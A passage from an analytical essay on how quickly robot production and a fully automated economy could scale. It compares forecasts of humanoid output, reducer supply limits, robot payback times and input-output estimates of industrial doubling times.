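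The figures for industrial robots are harder to reconcile. IFR reports that factories worldwide installed just over 600,000 in 2025, 11% more than a year earlier, with 354,000 of them in China. But according to Rzeczpospolita, China's statistics bureau says that Chinese factories made 635,000 in the first seven months of 2026 alone. Exports cannot explain the gap, because IFR's total covers the whole world. Growth cannot explain it either, because the bureau's figure was up by nearly 29%, which means that China had already made about 490,000 in the same months of 2025. The bureau probably counts kinds of machine that IFR leaves out.

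The two series also grow at different rates. The federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, a pace at which installations would take about ten years to double. Chinese output by the bureau's definition was still growing by 26% in October 2026, according to Global Times' *China’s economy generally stable in October, powered by innovation, industrial upgrading* (2026), and would double in three years at that rate. Denain and Rivière's figure of 570,000 robot arms is close to the federation's count, so their eight-year doubling time may be too long for the wider class of machines.

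### Growth after a sudden rise in demand

If robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, companies would want far more of them. To judge how production might respond, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war caused a similar jump in demand. For each case, they compared the annual growth factor of production before and after the jump.

| Case | Before | After | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
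| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 |
| First-person-view drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

They conclude that a shock multiplies the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Synthetic rubber is far above this range, fighter planes are at its upper edge, and drones are below it. The United States had almost no synthetic rubber industry before the war, so any rapid build-up would have produced a high ratio. Even with government money, the build-up took four years.

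The 32% annual growth rate for drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera seems much too low. Denain and Rivière write that production of these drones rose from small workshops to more than 2 million a year, so the row may describe a broader category of drones.

Multiplying the yearly factor by a ratio r is the same as adding ln r to the continuous growth rate:

growth rate after = growth rate before + ln r.

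For ratios between 1.4 and 2.2, the shock adds 0.34 to 0.79 per year to the growth rate. Quadruped production, which now grows at 0.83 per year, would grow at 1.17 to 1.62, and its doubling time would fall from ten months to between five and seven. Denain and Rivière give five to eight months. For drones, wheeled robots and arms, they give doubling times of 10 to 16 months, although arms would need almost 20 months at a ratio of 1.4.

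This method assumes that a shock adds the same amount to growth in a slow industry as in a fast one. American tanks give that some support, since their production was already growing 2.57-fold a year and still sped up by a ratio within the range. But there are only six cases, all from wars, when governments can order companies to change what they make. On the other hand, robots that could replace much of the world's manual labour would be worth more than any product in the table, and orders for them would not stop when a war ended. Denain and Rivière do not know whether their cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic for robots.

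They then work through a scenario in which the shock comes at the end of 2027. They assume that by then humanoid production has reached about 200,000 a year and its growth has slowed to a doubling every nine months. That is a growth factor of 2.5 per year, which the shock raises to between 3.5 and 5.5. Three years at those rates multiply production by 44 to 170, which gives roughly 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. The starting figure still looks reasonable, because shipments in the third quarter of 2026 correspond to about 64,000 a year and, doubling every nine months, would pass 200,000 in late 2027.

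### The parts that would run short

Denain and Rivière also divide the world's yearly output of each part by the number that one robot needs, because past growth rates do not show whether suppliers could keep up. The result is the most robots that today's suppliers could support each year if they sold only to robot makers.

Most parts are plentiful. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them. Batteries, bearings and wiring are similarly abundant. The world's annual production of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million humanoids. Its production of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure the force and position of a joint, would be enough for 1.25 million.

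The lowest limits come from reducers, the gearboxes in a robot's joints. Humanoids use three kinds.

| Reducer | Typical place | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planetary | thighs and other load-bearing joints | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal | elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave | wrists, fingers and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1,000,000 |

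The limit of 500,000 is about 30 times the humanoid output of 2025 but only ten times what Counterpoint expected for 2026. If production kept doubling every seven months, manufacturers would reach it in about two years. The real limit is lower, because other industries need reducers too. If they kept half of the cycloidal ones, manufacturers could build only 250,000 humanoids a year. Designers could swap one kind of reducer for another, but even if all 17 million were interchangeable, they would be enough for only about 770,000 humanoids with 22 each.

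The robot with these 22 reducers is fairly simple and lacks dexterous hands, and other humanoids have up to 40. In People's Daily Online's *Humanoid robots fuel growth of related industries* (2026), an engineer at a company that makes steel for robot motors says that a humanoid typically has 40 to 50 motors or more. Some motors drive screws and don't need a rotary reducer, but the count suggests that 22 reducers is low for many current designs.

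Dexterous hands would add many more actuators, the motorised units that move a robot's joints. Denain and Rivière put the current version of Tesla's Optimus at roughly 50 in each hand. If each of these needed a strain wave reducer, a robot would need 112 reducers instead of 12, and today's output would be enough for only about 107,000 robots. Denain and Rivière say more cautiously that the total number of reducers could triple or more. Finger reducers are also much smaller than the others, so existing factories might not be able to make enough of them even with spare capacity. But warehouses and simple assembly lines can probably use robots with plain grippers.

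Reducer production should be easier to expand than chip production. The parts need micrometre rather than nanometre precision and can be made without clean rooms, and new Chinese suppliers are already competing with the established Japanese ones. Denain and Rivière expect output to grow at least twofold by 2028 and fourfold by 2030, in line with current plans. They think it could grow 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

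Ordinary materials are a smaller problem. People's Daily Online quotes an estimate that 10,000 humanoids need 100 tonnes of electrical steel, the kind used in motors. At that rate, ten million humanoids would need 100,000 tonnes, about 0.5% of the 19.6 million tonnes China made in 2025. But the steel has to be unusually thin, and one company needed a year and more than 600 trial formulations to develop its version.

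Parts can also be hard to use even when there are enough of them. Li Deping of Jinan University told People's Daily Online that humanoid makers have no common standards for components, so engineers must calibrate the movements of each model separately. Denain and Rivière don't account for this in their ceilings. The problem would probably matter less once a few designs dominated the market.

### Floor space for ten million humanoids

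To estimate the size of the factories, Denain and Rivière start from RoboFab, a plant of 70,000 square feet (6,500 square metres) that belongs to the American company Agility Robotics. Agility's target is 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume that the plant will reach 60% of this:

6,000 robots / 70,000 square feet = 0.086 robots per square foot per year.

They round this to 0.09, close to a car factory's 0.1 vehicles per square foot. At that density, building ten million humanoids a year would need about 110 million square feet, or roughly 10 million square metres. They base their comparison with 20 Tesla plants on this figure.

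RoboFab makes only 150 to 500 robots a year. Even at 500, factories with its current output per square foot would need 1.4 billion square feet in total, about 13 times the lower estimate. The similarity to car factories makes the lower estimate more believable. So does UBTech's new plant, which has a stated capacity of 10,000 robots a year on 14,000 square metres and would imply a total of 14 million square metres. But that capacity is also a company's claim, so the calculation describes how productive robot factories might be once they are mature.

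The number of workers is less certain. Denain and Rivière's range of 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff is based on battery and car plants, whereas Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab. At RoboFab's staffing ratio, 110 million square feet would need nearly 800,000 workers. Denain and Rivière note that using RoboFab would give a higher figure, but they expect larger plants to need fewer people per robot. Finding 800,000 workers would not be impossible for China, but training them would be a much larger task than training 120,000. None of these figures includes the people who make the motors, reducers and other parts.

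### How many robots by the end of 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits into a forecast for the same scenario, a demand shock at the end of 2027. The table shows the yearly production rate they think the world could reach three years later.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Near or beyond the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | above 15 million |
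| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

The humanoid figures are lower than the 10 to 30 million from the wartime comparison. New factories take at least six to nine months to build, even in China, so companies would spend much of 2028 preparing and have only about two years to produce humanoids at full speed. Building more than 15 million would require reducer suppliers to do unusually well, and the robots would probably need simple hands. Drone production could increase sooner because, as Ukraine has shown, drones do not need large purpose-built factories.

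Ordinary market forecasts are lower still. IDC expects more than 510,000 humanoids a year by 2030, and Smart Analytics Global expects half a million. Bank of America expects 1.2 million, according to The Straits Times, but its forecast of 90,000 for 2026 already looks too high after 38,000 in nine months. These analysts presumably expect robots to improve gradually. Denain and Rivière instead assume that robots will be able to do most manual work within about a year of late 2026, when factories were still testing them in small numbers. If robots reach that ability later, production will start from a higher level, but the dates in the forecast will also be later.

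Ten million humanoids a year would still be few compared with the billions of people who do physical work. If production stayed at that rate, building a billion would take a century.

### Could car factories make a billion robots a year?

A much higher estimate comes from Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a set of rough calculations. Todd points out that carmakers switched to tanks and planes within a few years in the Second World War, and asks what would happen if they switched to robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which he takes to weigh 1,500 kg each. He assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that half of the industry's capacity, measured by weight, carries over to robots:

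90 million × 1,500 kg × 0.5 / 80 kg ≈ 840 million robots a year.

He rounds this to a billion and suggests that the conversion might take less than five years. He expects enough demand because a robot might eventually cost less than a dollar an hour to run. He thinks the build-up would take much longer if carmakers could not convert their factories. Going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion takes about 17 years even if production doubles every year.

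Weight is probably the wrong measure for estimating how many robots a car factory could make, because much of a car's weight is in large, simple pieces of metal, while a robot has dozens of small precision joints. Denain and Rivière's densities, 0.1 cars and 0.09 robots per square foot, imply that a converted car factory would make slightly fewer robots than it made cars. The whole industry would then produce about 80 million robots a year, a tenth of Todd's figure. A robot is smaller than a car, so a mature factory might make more, but to reach Todd's figure it would have to make more than nine robots in place of each car.

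The parts would be even harder to supply. A billion humanoids with 22 reducers each would need 22 billion reducers a year, about 1,300 times today's output, and Denain and Rivière consider at most a 30-fold increase plausible by 2030. A commenter on Todd's post similarly objected that a large factory depends on a whole region of suppliers, that comparable precision machines are still built by hand, and that moving humanoids from the laboratory to mass production would take 20 years. His timeline seems too pessimistic, given that companies shipped tens of thousands of humanoids in 2026, but his point about suppliers is strong. Todd himself says that some other input, such as a particular sensor, might become the bottleneck.

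A commenter on the post guessed that growth could be faster. If people ran the build-up as they did in the Second World War, the commenter thought, production might grow tenfold every year and reach a billion robots a year in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge, reaching that rate might take only about one year. The commenter suggested that such an AI could study the records of existing companies and, within a week, plan how to refit factories to make a million robots a year, and that people could carry out the plan in six months.

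Growing from 50,000 robots a year to a billion in five years requires production to multiply by more than seven each year. The fastest case in Denain and Rivière's table, synthetic rubber, grew 4.65-fold, and it started from almost nothing. The superintelligent version is harder to test against history. Its six months for refitting a factory is close to the eight to ten months Ford took to convert a large plant in Kentucky to electric cars. But to reach a billion within the year, production would have to grow another thousandfold in the following six months, and suppliers would need new factories in that time too.

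The estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about what is scarce. Todd counts the car industry's total capacity and assumes that suppliers can adapt, while Denain and Rivière start from the parts those suppliers make today. Todd also includes help with construction from AI managers and early robots, which he guesses could make the build-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones. Denain and Rivière leave both out and look only three years past the shock. Two more years of growth at a similar rate would bring their upper figures to hundreds of millions, so the gap is smaller than it first appears if reducer production can keep growing that fast.

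### What AI could add by directing human workers

Before AI has capable robots to control, it might raise production by directing people. Davidson and Hadshar expect a tenfold gain from this, which they get by multiplying three factors (2, 3 and 2) and rounding the result down from 12.

Davidson and Hadshar support the first factor, the doubling of each worker's output, by noting that American labourers earn between $13 and $26 an hour, and that the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. The wages are weak evidence because they compare low-paid workers with well-paid ones. If the average is halfway between, at $19.50, the best-paid labourers earn only a third more than average. The studies of output are more relevant, but a doubling is the top of their range and would require the average worker to match the very best. Some of the best workers' advantage comes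 from strength or years of practice, which an AI cannot pass on through an earpiece. On an assembly line, a faster worker may also have to wait for everyone else. Davidson and Hadshar reply in part that AI might make people better than today's best workers.

The tripling from better organisation probably overlaps with the first factor, since a well-run firm may hire better workers or train them better. Economists also often measure a firm's productivity by the value of what it sells, so a firm that can charge higher prices looks more productive even if it makes no more goods.

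The last factor depends on the country. The number of manual workers can double only if at least as many people are available from other jobs or outside the workforce. That may be possible in a rich country where AI has taken over most office work, but is much less likely where most people already do physical work.

Even if each factor were right, they would multiply fully only if machines were not scarce. Suppose that output is proportional to

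M × K^0.4 × L^0.6,

where K is the number of machines, L is the amount of effective labour and M is how well firms use both. The exponents are only illustrative. Doubling the number of workers and doubling what each can do makes L four times as large, but with the same machines, output rises by a factor of only 4^0.6, or 2.3. Tripling M brings the total to about 7. If the overlap between good firms and good workers reduces that tripling to 1.7, the total is about 4. Firms could recover some of the difference by running their machines at night, when many now stand idle.

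The gain would also vary between industries. If reducer factories could make ten times as many reducers with the same machines, today's suppliers could support 5 million humanoids a year instead of 500,000. Better instructions to staff could not raise output in this way at a smelter or power station that already runs day and night near full capacity, yet a tenfold rise in manufacturing would need far more metal and electricity.

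## How long a robot takes to pay for itself

A robot's payback time is how long it takes to produce value equal to its cost. If a robot costs $100,000 and does $200,000 worth of work a year, its owner can buy a second one after six months. If growth depended only on payback time, the number of robots could double every six months. Three published calculations give payback times between six weeks and six months, but the people who made them all give slower figures for growth.

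### Three versions of the calculation

Davidson and Hadshar imagine humanoids that cost as much as today's robots but can do any physical task as well as a person. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. They assume a robot does three times as much work as a person because it runs day and night, and that this doubles because AI directs it as well as the best workers direct themselves. Its work is worth $240,000 a year. They put its price at $100,000, from a range of $30,000 to $150,000, so it pays for itself in five months.

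Binder considers a $30,000 robot that replaces one worker costing $30 an hour. Working around the clock, it does $720 worth of work a day and covers its price in six weeks. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, multiply a $50,000 salary by five to account for the robot's longer hours, then subtract $25,000 a year for electricity, computing, maintenance and wear. That leaves $225,000 a year on a $100,000 robot, which they give as a 200% yearly return.

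| | Davidson and Hadshar | Binder | MacAskill and Moorhouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Price of the robot | $100,000 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Pay of the worker it replaces | $40,000 a year | $30 an hour | $50,000 a year |
| Robot's advantage | 3× the hours, 2× the productivity | works all 8,760 hours of the year | 5× the hours |
| Value of its work per year | $240,000 | $263,000 | $250,000 |
| Running costs per year | not counted | not counted | $25,000 |
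| Payback time | 5 months | 6 weeks | just over 5 months |

The value of the work is almost the same in all three, so nearly all of the difference comes from the price of the robot. Davidson and Hadshar's robot would pay for itself in six and a half weeks at Binder's price, while Binder's robot would take about four and a half months at $100,000.

Binder uses the price he expects once companies make as many robots as cars, while the other two calculations use present prices. Some humanoids already cost less than $30,000. Unitree sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for a price of $20,000 for Optimus. Todd estimates that a thousandfold increase in production would cut the price from $100,000 to about $10,000, if each doubling lowers costs by 20%. But no robot today can do everything a manual worker does, and a robot capable of that might need better hands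 and more expensive joints.

The estimates of the work's value agree partly by coincidence, since Binder assumes higher pay and no speed advantage. All three calculations also depend on robots working almost without a break. Davidson and Hadshar's robot would take 15 months to pay for itself if it worked a single shift, and two and a half years if it were also no better than an average worker.

Running costs could also lengthen the payback time, at least at first. Todd allows a third of the purchase price per year for maintenance and says that the AI controlling a robot might initially cost as much as $10 an hour. For a $100,000 robot that runs continuously, this comes to about $121,000 a year, almost five times what MacAskill and Moorhouse allow. With these costs, their payback time would rise to a little over nine months. Todd expects the cost of the AI to become negligible within six years.

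### From payback to doubling

Suppose the owners of robots spend all their income on more robots as soon as they receive it. The stock then grows at a continuous rate equal to yearly income divided by price, and

doubling time = 0.693 × payback time.

A payback time of five months would give a doubling time of three and a half months, because the new robots start earning before the old ones have finished paying for themselves. Outside investment could make growth faster still. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect such high returns to attract so much of it that growth would depend on how quickly manufacturers could build robots, at least until the market was saturated. Investors are already financing growth in this way. Humanoid production has been doubling about every seven months, although few of the robots can have earned back their price.

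The payback time indicates how much owners would want more robots, but not how fast anyone can make them. That depends on factories, and the price of a robot includes only a small charge for the factory that made it. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and makes 10,000 robots a year for ten years. This adds $10,000 to the price of each robot. But if the number of robots is to double every year, the number of factories must double too. The cost of a new factory must then be spread over the 10,000 robots made in one year, which comes to $100,000 each.

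Davidson and Hadshar correct for this by multiplying the factory part of a robot's cost by

(years over which owners now spread the cost of a factory) / (doubling time in years).

If owners spread the cost over ten years, the factor is 24 for a five-month doubling time, 10 for one year and 5 for two years. Davidson and Hadshar think robots could pay for themselves with a two-year doubling time. A robot does almost five times as much work in two years as in five months (they say six times), while the factory part of its cost is five times as high as it would be if spread over ten years.

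They don't say how much of a robot's price pays for factories. Let this share be f, the price p, the value of a year's work v and the doubling time T. Their correction then amounts to

vT = p(1 − f) + pf × 10/T.

The left side is what a robot earns in one doubling time, and the right side is the cost of another robot with its share of the new factories. Solving for T gives these doubling times:

| Share of the price that pays for factories | $100,000 robot doing $240,000 of work a year | $30,000 robot doing $263,000 of work a year |
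| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5 months | 6 weeks |
| 20% | 1.1 years | 6 months |
| 50% | 1.6 years | 9 months |
| All | 2.0 years | 1.1 years |

For the $100,000 robot, any share above about a fifth gives one to two years, the range Davidson and Hadshar reach. Binder's robot pays for itself more than three and a half times as fast as theirs, but according to the equation, its numbers double only about twice as fast once factories make up a large part of the cost.

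Building factories faster also costs more. Davidson and Hadshar say that a new factory takes one to two years to build and that a five-month doubling time would require builders to finish in weeks, which they call a 50-fold speed-up. That figure seems too high, since cutting one or two years to two months would be a 6- to 12-fold speed-up. Even this smaller speed-up would be very expensive and might be impossible with present methods. Davidson and Hadshar expect little extra cost at a doubling time of two years.

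They then shorten their estimate from one to two years to "about 1 year or less", because AI could replace the engineers and managers whose pay is included in the price of a robot. They argue that if this pay is half the cost, the doubling time halves. By the equation above, however, halving every cost, including the cost of factories, shortens the doubling time by only about 30%, to between 0.7 and 1.4 years. The reduction is smaller because faster growth gives each generation of robots less time to pay for new factories, which cancels part of the saving. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from this method that the doubling time could be about a year, but not much less.

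The correction for new factories matters only once robot makers have run out of existing factories to convert. Until then, they could expand by outbidding other industries for buildings and machines, so the ordinary price of a robot would be a better guide to its cost.

### When robots are no longer scarce

A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while labour is scarce. On Davidson and Hadshar's assumptions, 100 million robots would do as much work as 600 million people, and employers would not pay today's wages for all of it. Suppose again, for illustration, that output is proportional to K^0.4 × L^0.6, where K is the number of machines, L is the amount of labour, and robots count only as labour. If labour increases tenfold and the number of machines stays the same, the value of one more worker falls to 10^−0.4, or 40%, of what it was. A robot would then earn $96,000 a year and take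 just over a year to pay for itself. After a hundredfold increase, it would earn $38,000 a year and take more than two and a half years.

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, a later instalment of Binder's calculation, labour becomes nearly free after full automation. This need not slow physical growth, because a robot can lay just as many bricks an hour when bricklaying is cheap. Robots also become cheaper when other robots make them. Because the value of the work and the price of the robot both fall, the ratio between them is a poor guide to how fast production can grow.

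Binder uses the six-week payback only to argue that machine labour would be cheap. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, to estimate that a fully automated economy could double about once a year. He also finds that if robots and their chips cost ten times as much, the payback time would exceed a year but growth would hardly change, since robots and chips are a small part of what such an economy would have to build.

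### How fast factories could pay for more factories

Davidson and Hadshar give more weight to a second method, which counts all the capital in a factory instead of only the robots. They divide this capital by the factory's yearly value added, which is the value of its output minus the materials and services it buys. A factory with $1 billion of capital that adds $1 billion of value a year could in principle pay for a copy of itself in one year, or in two years if it added only $0.5 billion a year.

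For American manufacturing in 2022, they divide $5.4 trillion of capital by $2.6 trillion of value added and get about two years. Their note prints both amounts as billions, which doesn't affect the ratio, but official data show that they must be trillions. *Gross Domestic Product*, a table in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, lists value added as $2.67 trillion, a figure from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023* reproduces the bureau's estimates of capital by industry. Makers of nondurable goods, such as food and chemicals, held $2.81 trillion in 2022, and nine durable-goods industries held another $1.85 trillion. That total of $4.66 trillion leaves out computers and electrical equipment, so $5.4 trillion for all manufacturing is plausible.

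Manufacturers invest far less than this calculation assumes. The Census Bureau's *2022 ACES Summary* puts their capital spending at $314 billion that year, about 12% of value added. At that pace, they would need 17 years to buy as much capital as they already have, even if nothing wore out.

The two years are again a payback time. If manufacturers reinvested all their value added and new equipment started working immediately, capital would grow at 2.67/5.4, or 0.49 per year, and double in 1.4 years. If 10% of the capital wore out each year, it would double in 1.8 years. Reinvesting less would slow growth further. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in which automated factories could double in number every two years but use only 75% of their capacity to build new factories. Their number then grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

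The capital figure may include things that nobody would need to build again. *Private Fixed Investment* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2019) counts intellectual property as investment, along with buildings and equipment. The chemical industry, which includes drug companies, holds $1.49 trillion, more than a quarter of the $5.4 trillion total, and some of that is probably research. A new factory can use existing designs and software at almost no cost. If a quarter of the total were intellectual property, the physical part would pay for itself in about a year and a half.

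On the other hand, the calculation covers only manufacturing. A steelworks buys ore and electricity, and value added excludes both these purchases and the mines and power stations that supply them. American mining companies held $2.0 trillion of capital in 2022, more than a third as much as manufacturers held. A self-expanding industrial system would have to double that capital too. The two-year figure is also an average across bakeries, drug plants and machine makers, and the machine makers alone might reproduce their capital faster or slower.

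### Adjustments up and down

Davidson and Hadshar give two reasons why the doubling time could be longer than two years. The first is that complex factories often take more than a year to build, though Davidson and Hadshar think this effect is small because some companies have finished ambitious factories sooner. The second is that the two-year estimate leaves out the cost of labour, which they put at very roughly half the cost of producing capital. If half of value added went to wages, about $1.3 trillion would remain for new capital, and the doubling time would rise to four years.

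They think the lower cost of robots and running factories day and night more than offset this. That is plausible for a machine shop that closes in the evening, but many chemical plants, refineries and metalworks already run continuously. Those three industries hold almost two-fifths of manufacturing capital, according to the bureau's figures.

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to make existing equipment more productive by directing it better. This is their largest adjustment, and it might shorten the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. Their estimates of the gains from better-directed workers and better-run firms multiply to a factor of 6, but they choose a lower range because new factories are hard to build quickly. The adjustment would reduce their estimate from about two years to between six months and a year, and they conclude that the doubling time is roughly a year or less.

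### A year or a few years

Davidson and Hadshar conclude in their main text that robots might initially double in number "on the order of a year". This summarizes their two calculations, which assume present-day physical technology and plentiful AI to control it. At the end of the appendix, however, they judge that initial doubling times in the real world are likely to be "on the order of a few years" once machines can do all physical work.

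The more cautious phrase is surprising, because most of the reasons given just before it point towards faster growth. People would still be helping to make robots, and companies could convert existing factories. The remaining reason is that the numbers of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high. Those industries could draw workers, materials and machines from a much larger economy, which an entire industrial base could not do, so they are a better guide to the early build-up of robots than to the growth of a fully automated economy.

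When Davidson and Hadshar go on to estimate how fast growth could eventually become, they start from one year, not from a few.

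## How fast a whole industrial base could copy itself

Davidson and Hadshar's factory comparison leaves out mines and power stations but includes bakeries, which a growing robot industry could do without. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* avoids both problems. In it, Binder uses government statistics to trace each industry's purchases back through its suppliers, then calculates the maximum growth rate, which is the fastest steady rate at which a fully automated economy could expand if it reinvested everything it made.

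### What the tables record

An input-output table records what industries buy from each other. For example, it shows aluminium smelters buying electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft manufacturers buying aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed this kind of analysis in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers into tables. This takes years, so the most recent full tables cover 2017.

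In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and Binder reports that he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union. The steel projection is good evidence that such tables can trace a material through its uses, but weaker evidence that they can predict growth, which also depends on how much equipment each industry needs.

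Calculating growth therefore requires two more tables. One lists the equipment and structures that each industry holds per dollar of yearly output, in about 60 categories such as lorries, metalworking machines and warehouses. The other lists how much of this capital wears out each year, typically 10–20% of equipment and 2–4% of structures. Binder adds roads, water systems and publicly owned power plants because private firms depend on them, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. He leaves out intellectual property, whose inclusion may have inflated Davidson and Hadshar's figure for factory capital.

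Everything an economy makes has one of five uses:

output = materials and services that industries use up + replacement of worn-out capital + new capital + household consumption + exports.

To find the maximum growth rate, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero. Industries then put all their output into new capital, except what they need to supply each other and replace worn-out capital.

### A two-industry example

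Suppose an economy has only a machine industry and a materials industry. Each unit of machines takes 0.4 units of materials, and the materials industry uses up 0.2 units of its own product for every unit it makes. If the economy makes 100 units of machines a year, its output of materials, q, has to satisfy

q = 0.4 × 100 + 0.2q,

which gives q = 50.

Both industries also need machines to work with. The machine industry needs 1 unit for each unit of yearly output, and the materials industry needs 2. Together they hold 100 + 2 × 50 = 200 machines. If 10% of these wear out each year, 20 of the 100 new machines replace old ones and the other 80 add to the stock. The growth rate is

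g = 80 / 200 = 0.4 per year,

and the economy doubles in 0.693/0.4 = 1.7 years.

Half of all the machines are in the materials industry. A calculation that included only the machine makers would start with 100 machines, add the 100 they produce each year and subtract the 10 that wear out, giving a growth rate of 0.9 per year. This is more than twice the true rate, so the result depends heavily on how far back along the supply chain the calculation goes.

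If both industries run their machines for twice as many hours, they need only 100 machines for the same output. If 10% still wear out each year, 90 new machines are left to add to the stock of 100, so growth is 0.9 per year and the economy doubles in 0.8 years. Growth more than doubles because replacing worn-out machines now takes 10% of output instead of 20%. If machines wore out twice as fast when they ran twice as long, growth would be 0.8 per year.

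### The general calculation

The same reasoning works for any number of industries, but it needs more compact notation. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Let A be the table of inputs that industries use up, W the table of wear, and B the table of capital needs, each per unit of output. As Watkins explains in *Dynamic Input-Output Analysis*, the capital an economy needs is Bx, so the new capital it needs is B times the increase in output. With no consumption or exports, the balance becomes

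x = Ax + Wx + B(dx/dt).

In steady growth, every industry expands at the same rate g, so dx/dt = gx. Moving the first two terms to the left gives

(I − A − W)x = gBx,

where I is the table that leaves a list unchanged. The left side is what remains of each product after use and wear, and the right side is the new capital that growth at rate g requires.

Dividing both sides by g and undoing the table on the left turns this into an eigenvalue problem:

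(I − A − W)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x.

Applying a table to a list of outputs usually changes the proportions between them. An eigenvector is a list whose proportions stay the same because every entry is multiplied by the same factor, the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvector is the mix of industries that can grow steadily, and the eigenvalue is 1/g. In the two-industry example, the mix is two units of machines to one of materials, and the eigenvalue is 2.5 years. If its output stayed at the current level, the economy would take that long to add as many machines as it already has, on top of replacing those that wear out. This is in effect the payback time of the whole economy, and multiplying it by 0.693 gives the doubling time, just as for a single robot.

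A large table has many eigenvectors, but most of them would require some industries to produce negative amounts. Binder picks out the one that makes economic sense using the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which applies to tables without negative entries. In its simplest form, the theorem requires every industry to depend on every other, at least indirectly. Real industries don't, since making a lathe, for example, doesn't require chocolate. *Conditions for the Existence of a Balance Growth Solution* (Szyld, 1985) shows that all industries may still be able to grow steadily in this more realistic case, depending on how fast separate groups of industries could grow alone. In Binder's calculation, the fastest-growing economy contains no industries that make only consumer goods.

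Steady growth also makes output easier to measure, because every remaining industry doubles in the same time and there is no need to decide how many tonnes of cement are worth as much as a lorry. Binder doesn't try to convert his results into GDP, since prices would change drastically when machines made everything.

John von Neumann had already solved a more general version of the problem in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), which he presented at Princeton in 1932 and first published in German in 1938. His economy has a list of possible production processes, each of which turns certain goods into others in a fixed period. Several processes may make the same good. For any combination of processes, each good has a ratio of output to input, and the good with the smallest ratio limits how fast the whole economy can expand. Von Neumann proved that there is a single highest rate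 of expansion, and that it equals the rate of interest.

Von Neumann had to assume that people live on bare necessities and reinvest everything else, and that labour can expand without limit. The second assumption is false for an economy of human workers, which is a large part of why no real economy grows at its von Neumann rate. Full automation makes it much more realistic, because the workers are themselves products with an entry in the table.

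### American industry at different levels of use

The 2017 tables cover 402 industries, and Binder can match 398 of them to a product of the same kind. He first treats labour as free, then adds the robots and computers that would replace human workers. The table gives annual growth rates from his May 2026 revision, with doubling times in brackets.

| Utilization | Free labour | Robots and computing at expected cost | Robots and computing at ten times that cost |
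| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.9 years) | 0.72 (1.0 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.8 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.5 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

These rates assume that the economy already has the right mix of industries and that new capital starts producing as soon as it exists, but real factories take time to start up.

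Utilization is the share of the week in which equipment is in productive use. "Current" means that plants run as they did when the Census Bureau surveyed them. At full production, they use every machine throughout their existing shifts. In an emergency, such as a war, every plant works around the clock and stops only for maintenance, tool changes and cooling. In the last row, plants never stop, which is a theoretical limit. Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows, because robots could service machines faster than human crews and engineers could design plants for continuous operation.

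The emergency row is the safer guide. Going from emergency use to 168 hours a week adds almost 0.5 per year, twice as much as going from current use to emergency use, and it depends on doubtful data. The Census Bureau's survey covers only factories, so Binder takes the weekly hours for other industries from employment statistics (46 for mining and 40 for construction). These appear to be the hours of an average employee, not of the equipment. Many mines already work in shifts, and an excavator that crews already operate day and night could not run 3.7 times as long.

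How machines wear out matters less. Binder assumes that they lose the same share of their value each year however heavily they are used. This is reasonable for a pipeline, which rusts even when idle, but not for a cutting machine. If all wear rose in proportion to output, the growth rate would fall by about 0.025 at emergency utilization and by 0.09 at 168 hours a week. The true effect is probably smaller, because some of the wear in the official figures is obsolescence, which would disappear if technology stood still.

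### Why robots are a small part of the total

If robots cost what is expected, replacing workers with them lowers the growth rate by less than a tenth. A robot body that costs $30,000 and works almost all the time would replace about four workers, or $7,500 per worker. The AI would run in a data centre. Binder prices a server with eight AI chips at $275,000, or $425,000 with its share of the building, cooling, power supply and network. The server can do about 30 thousand trillion calculations a second.

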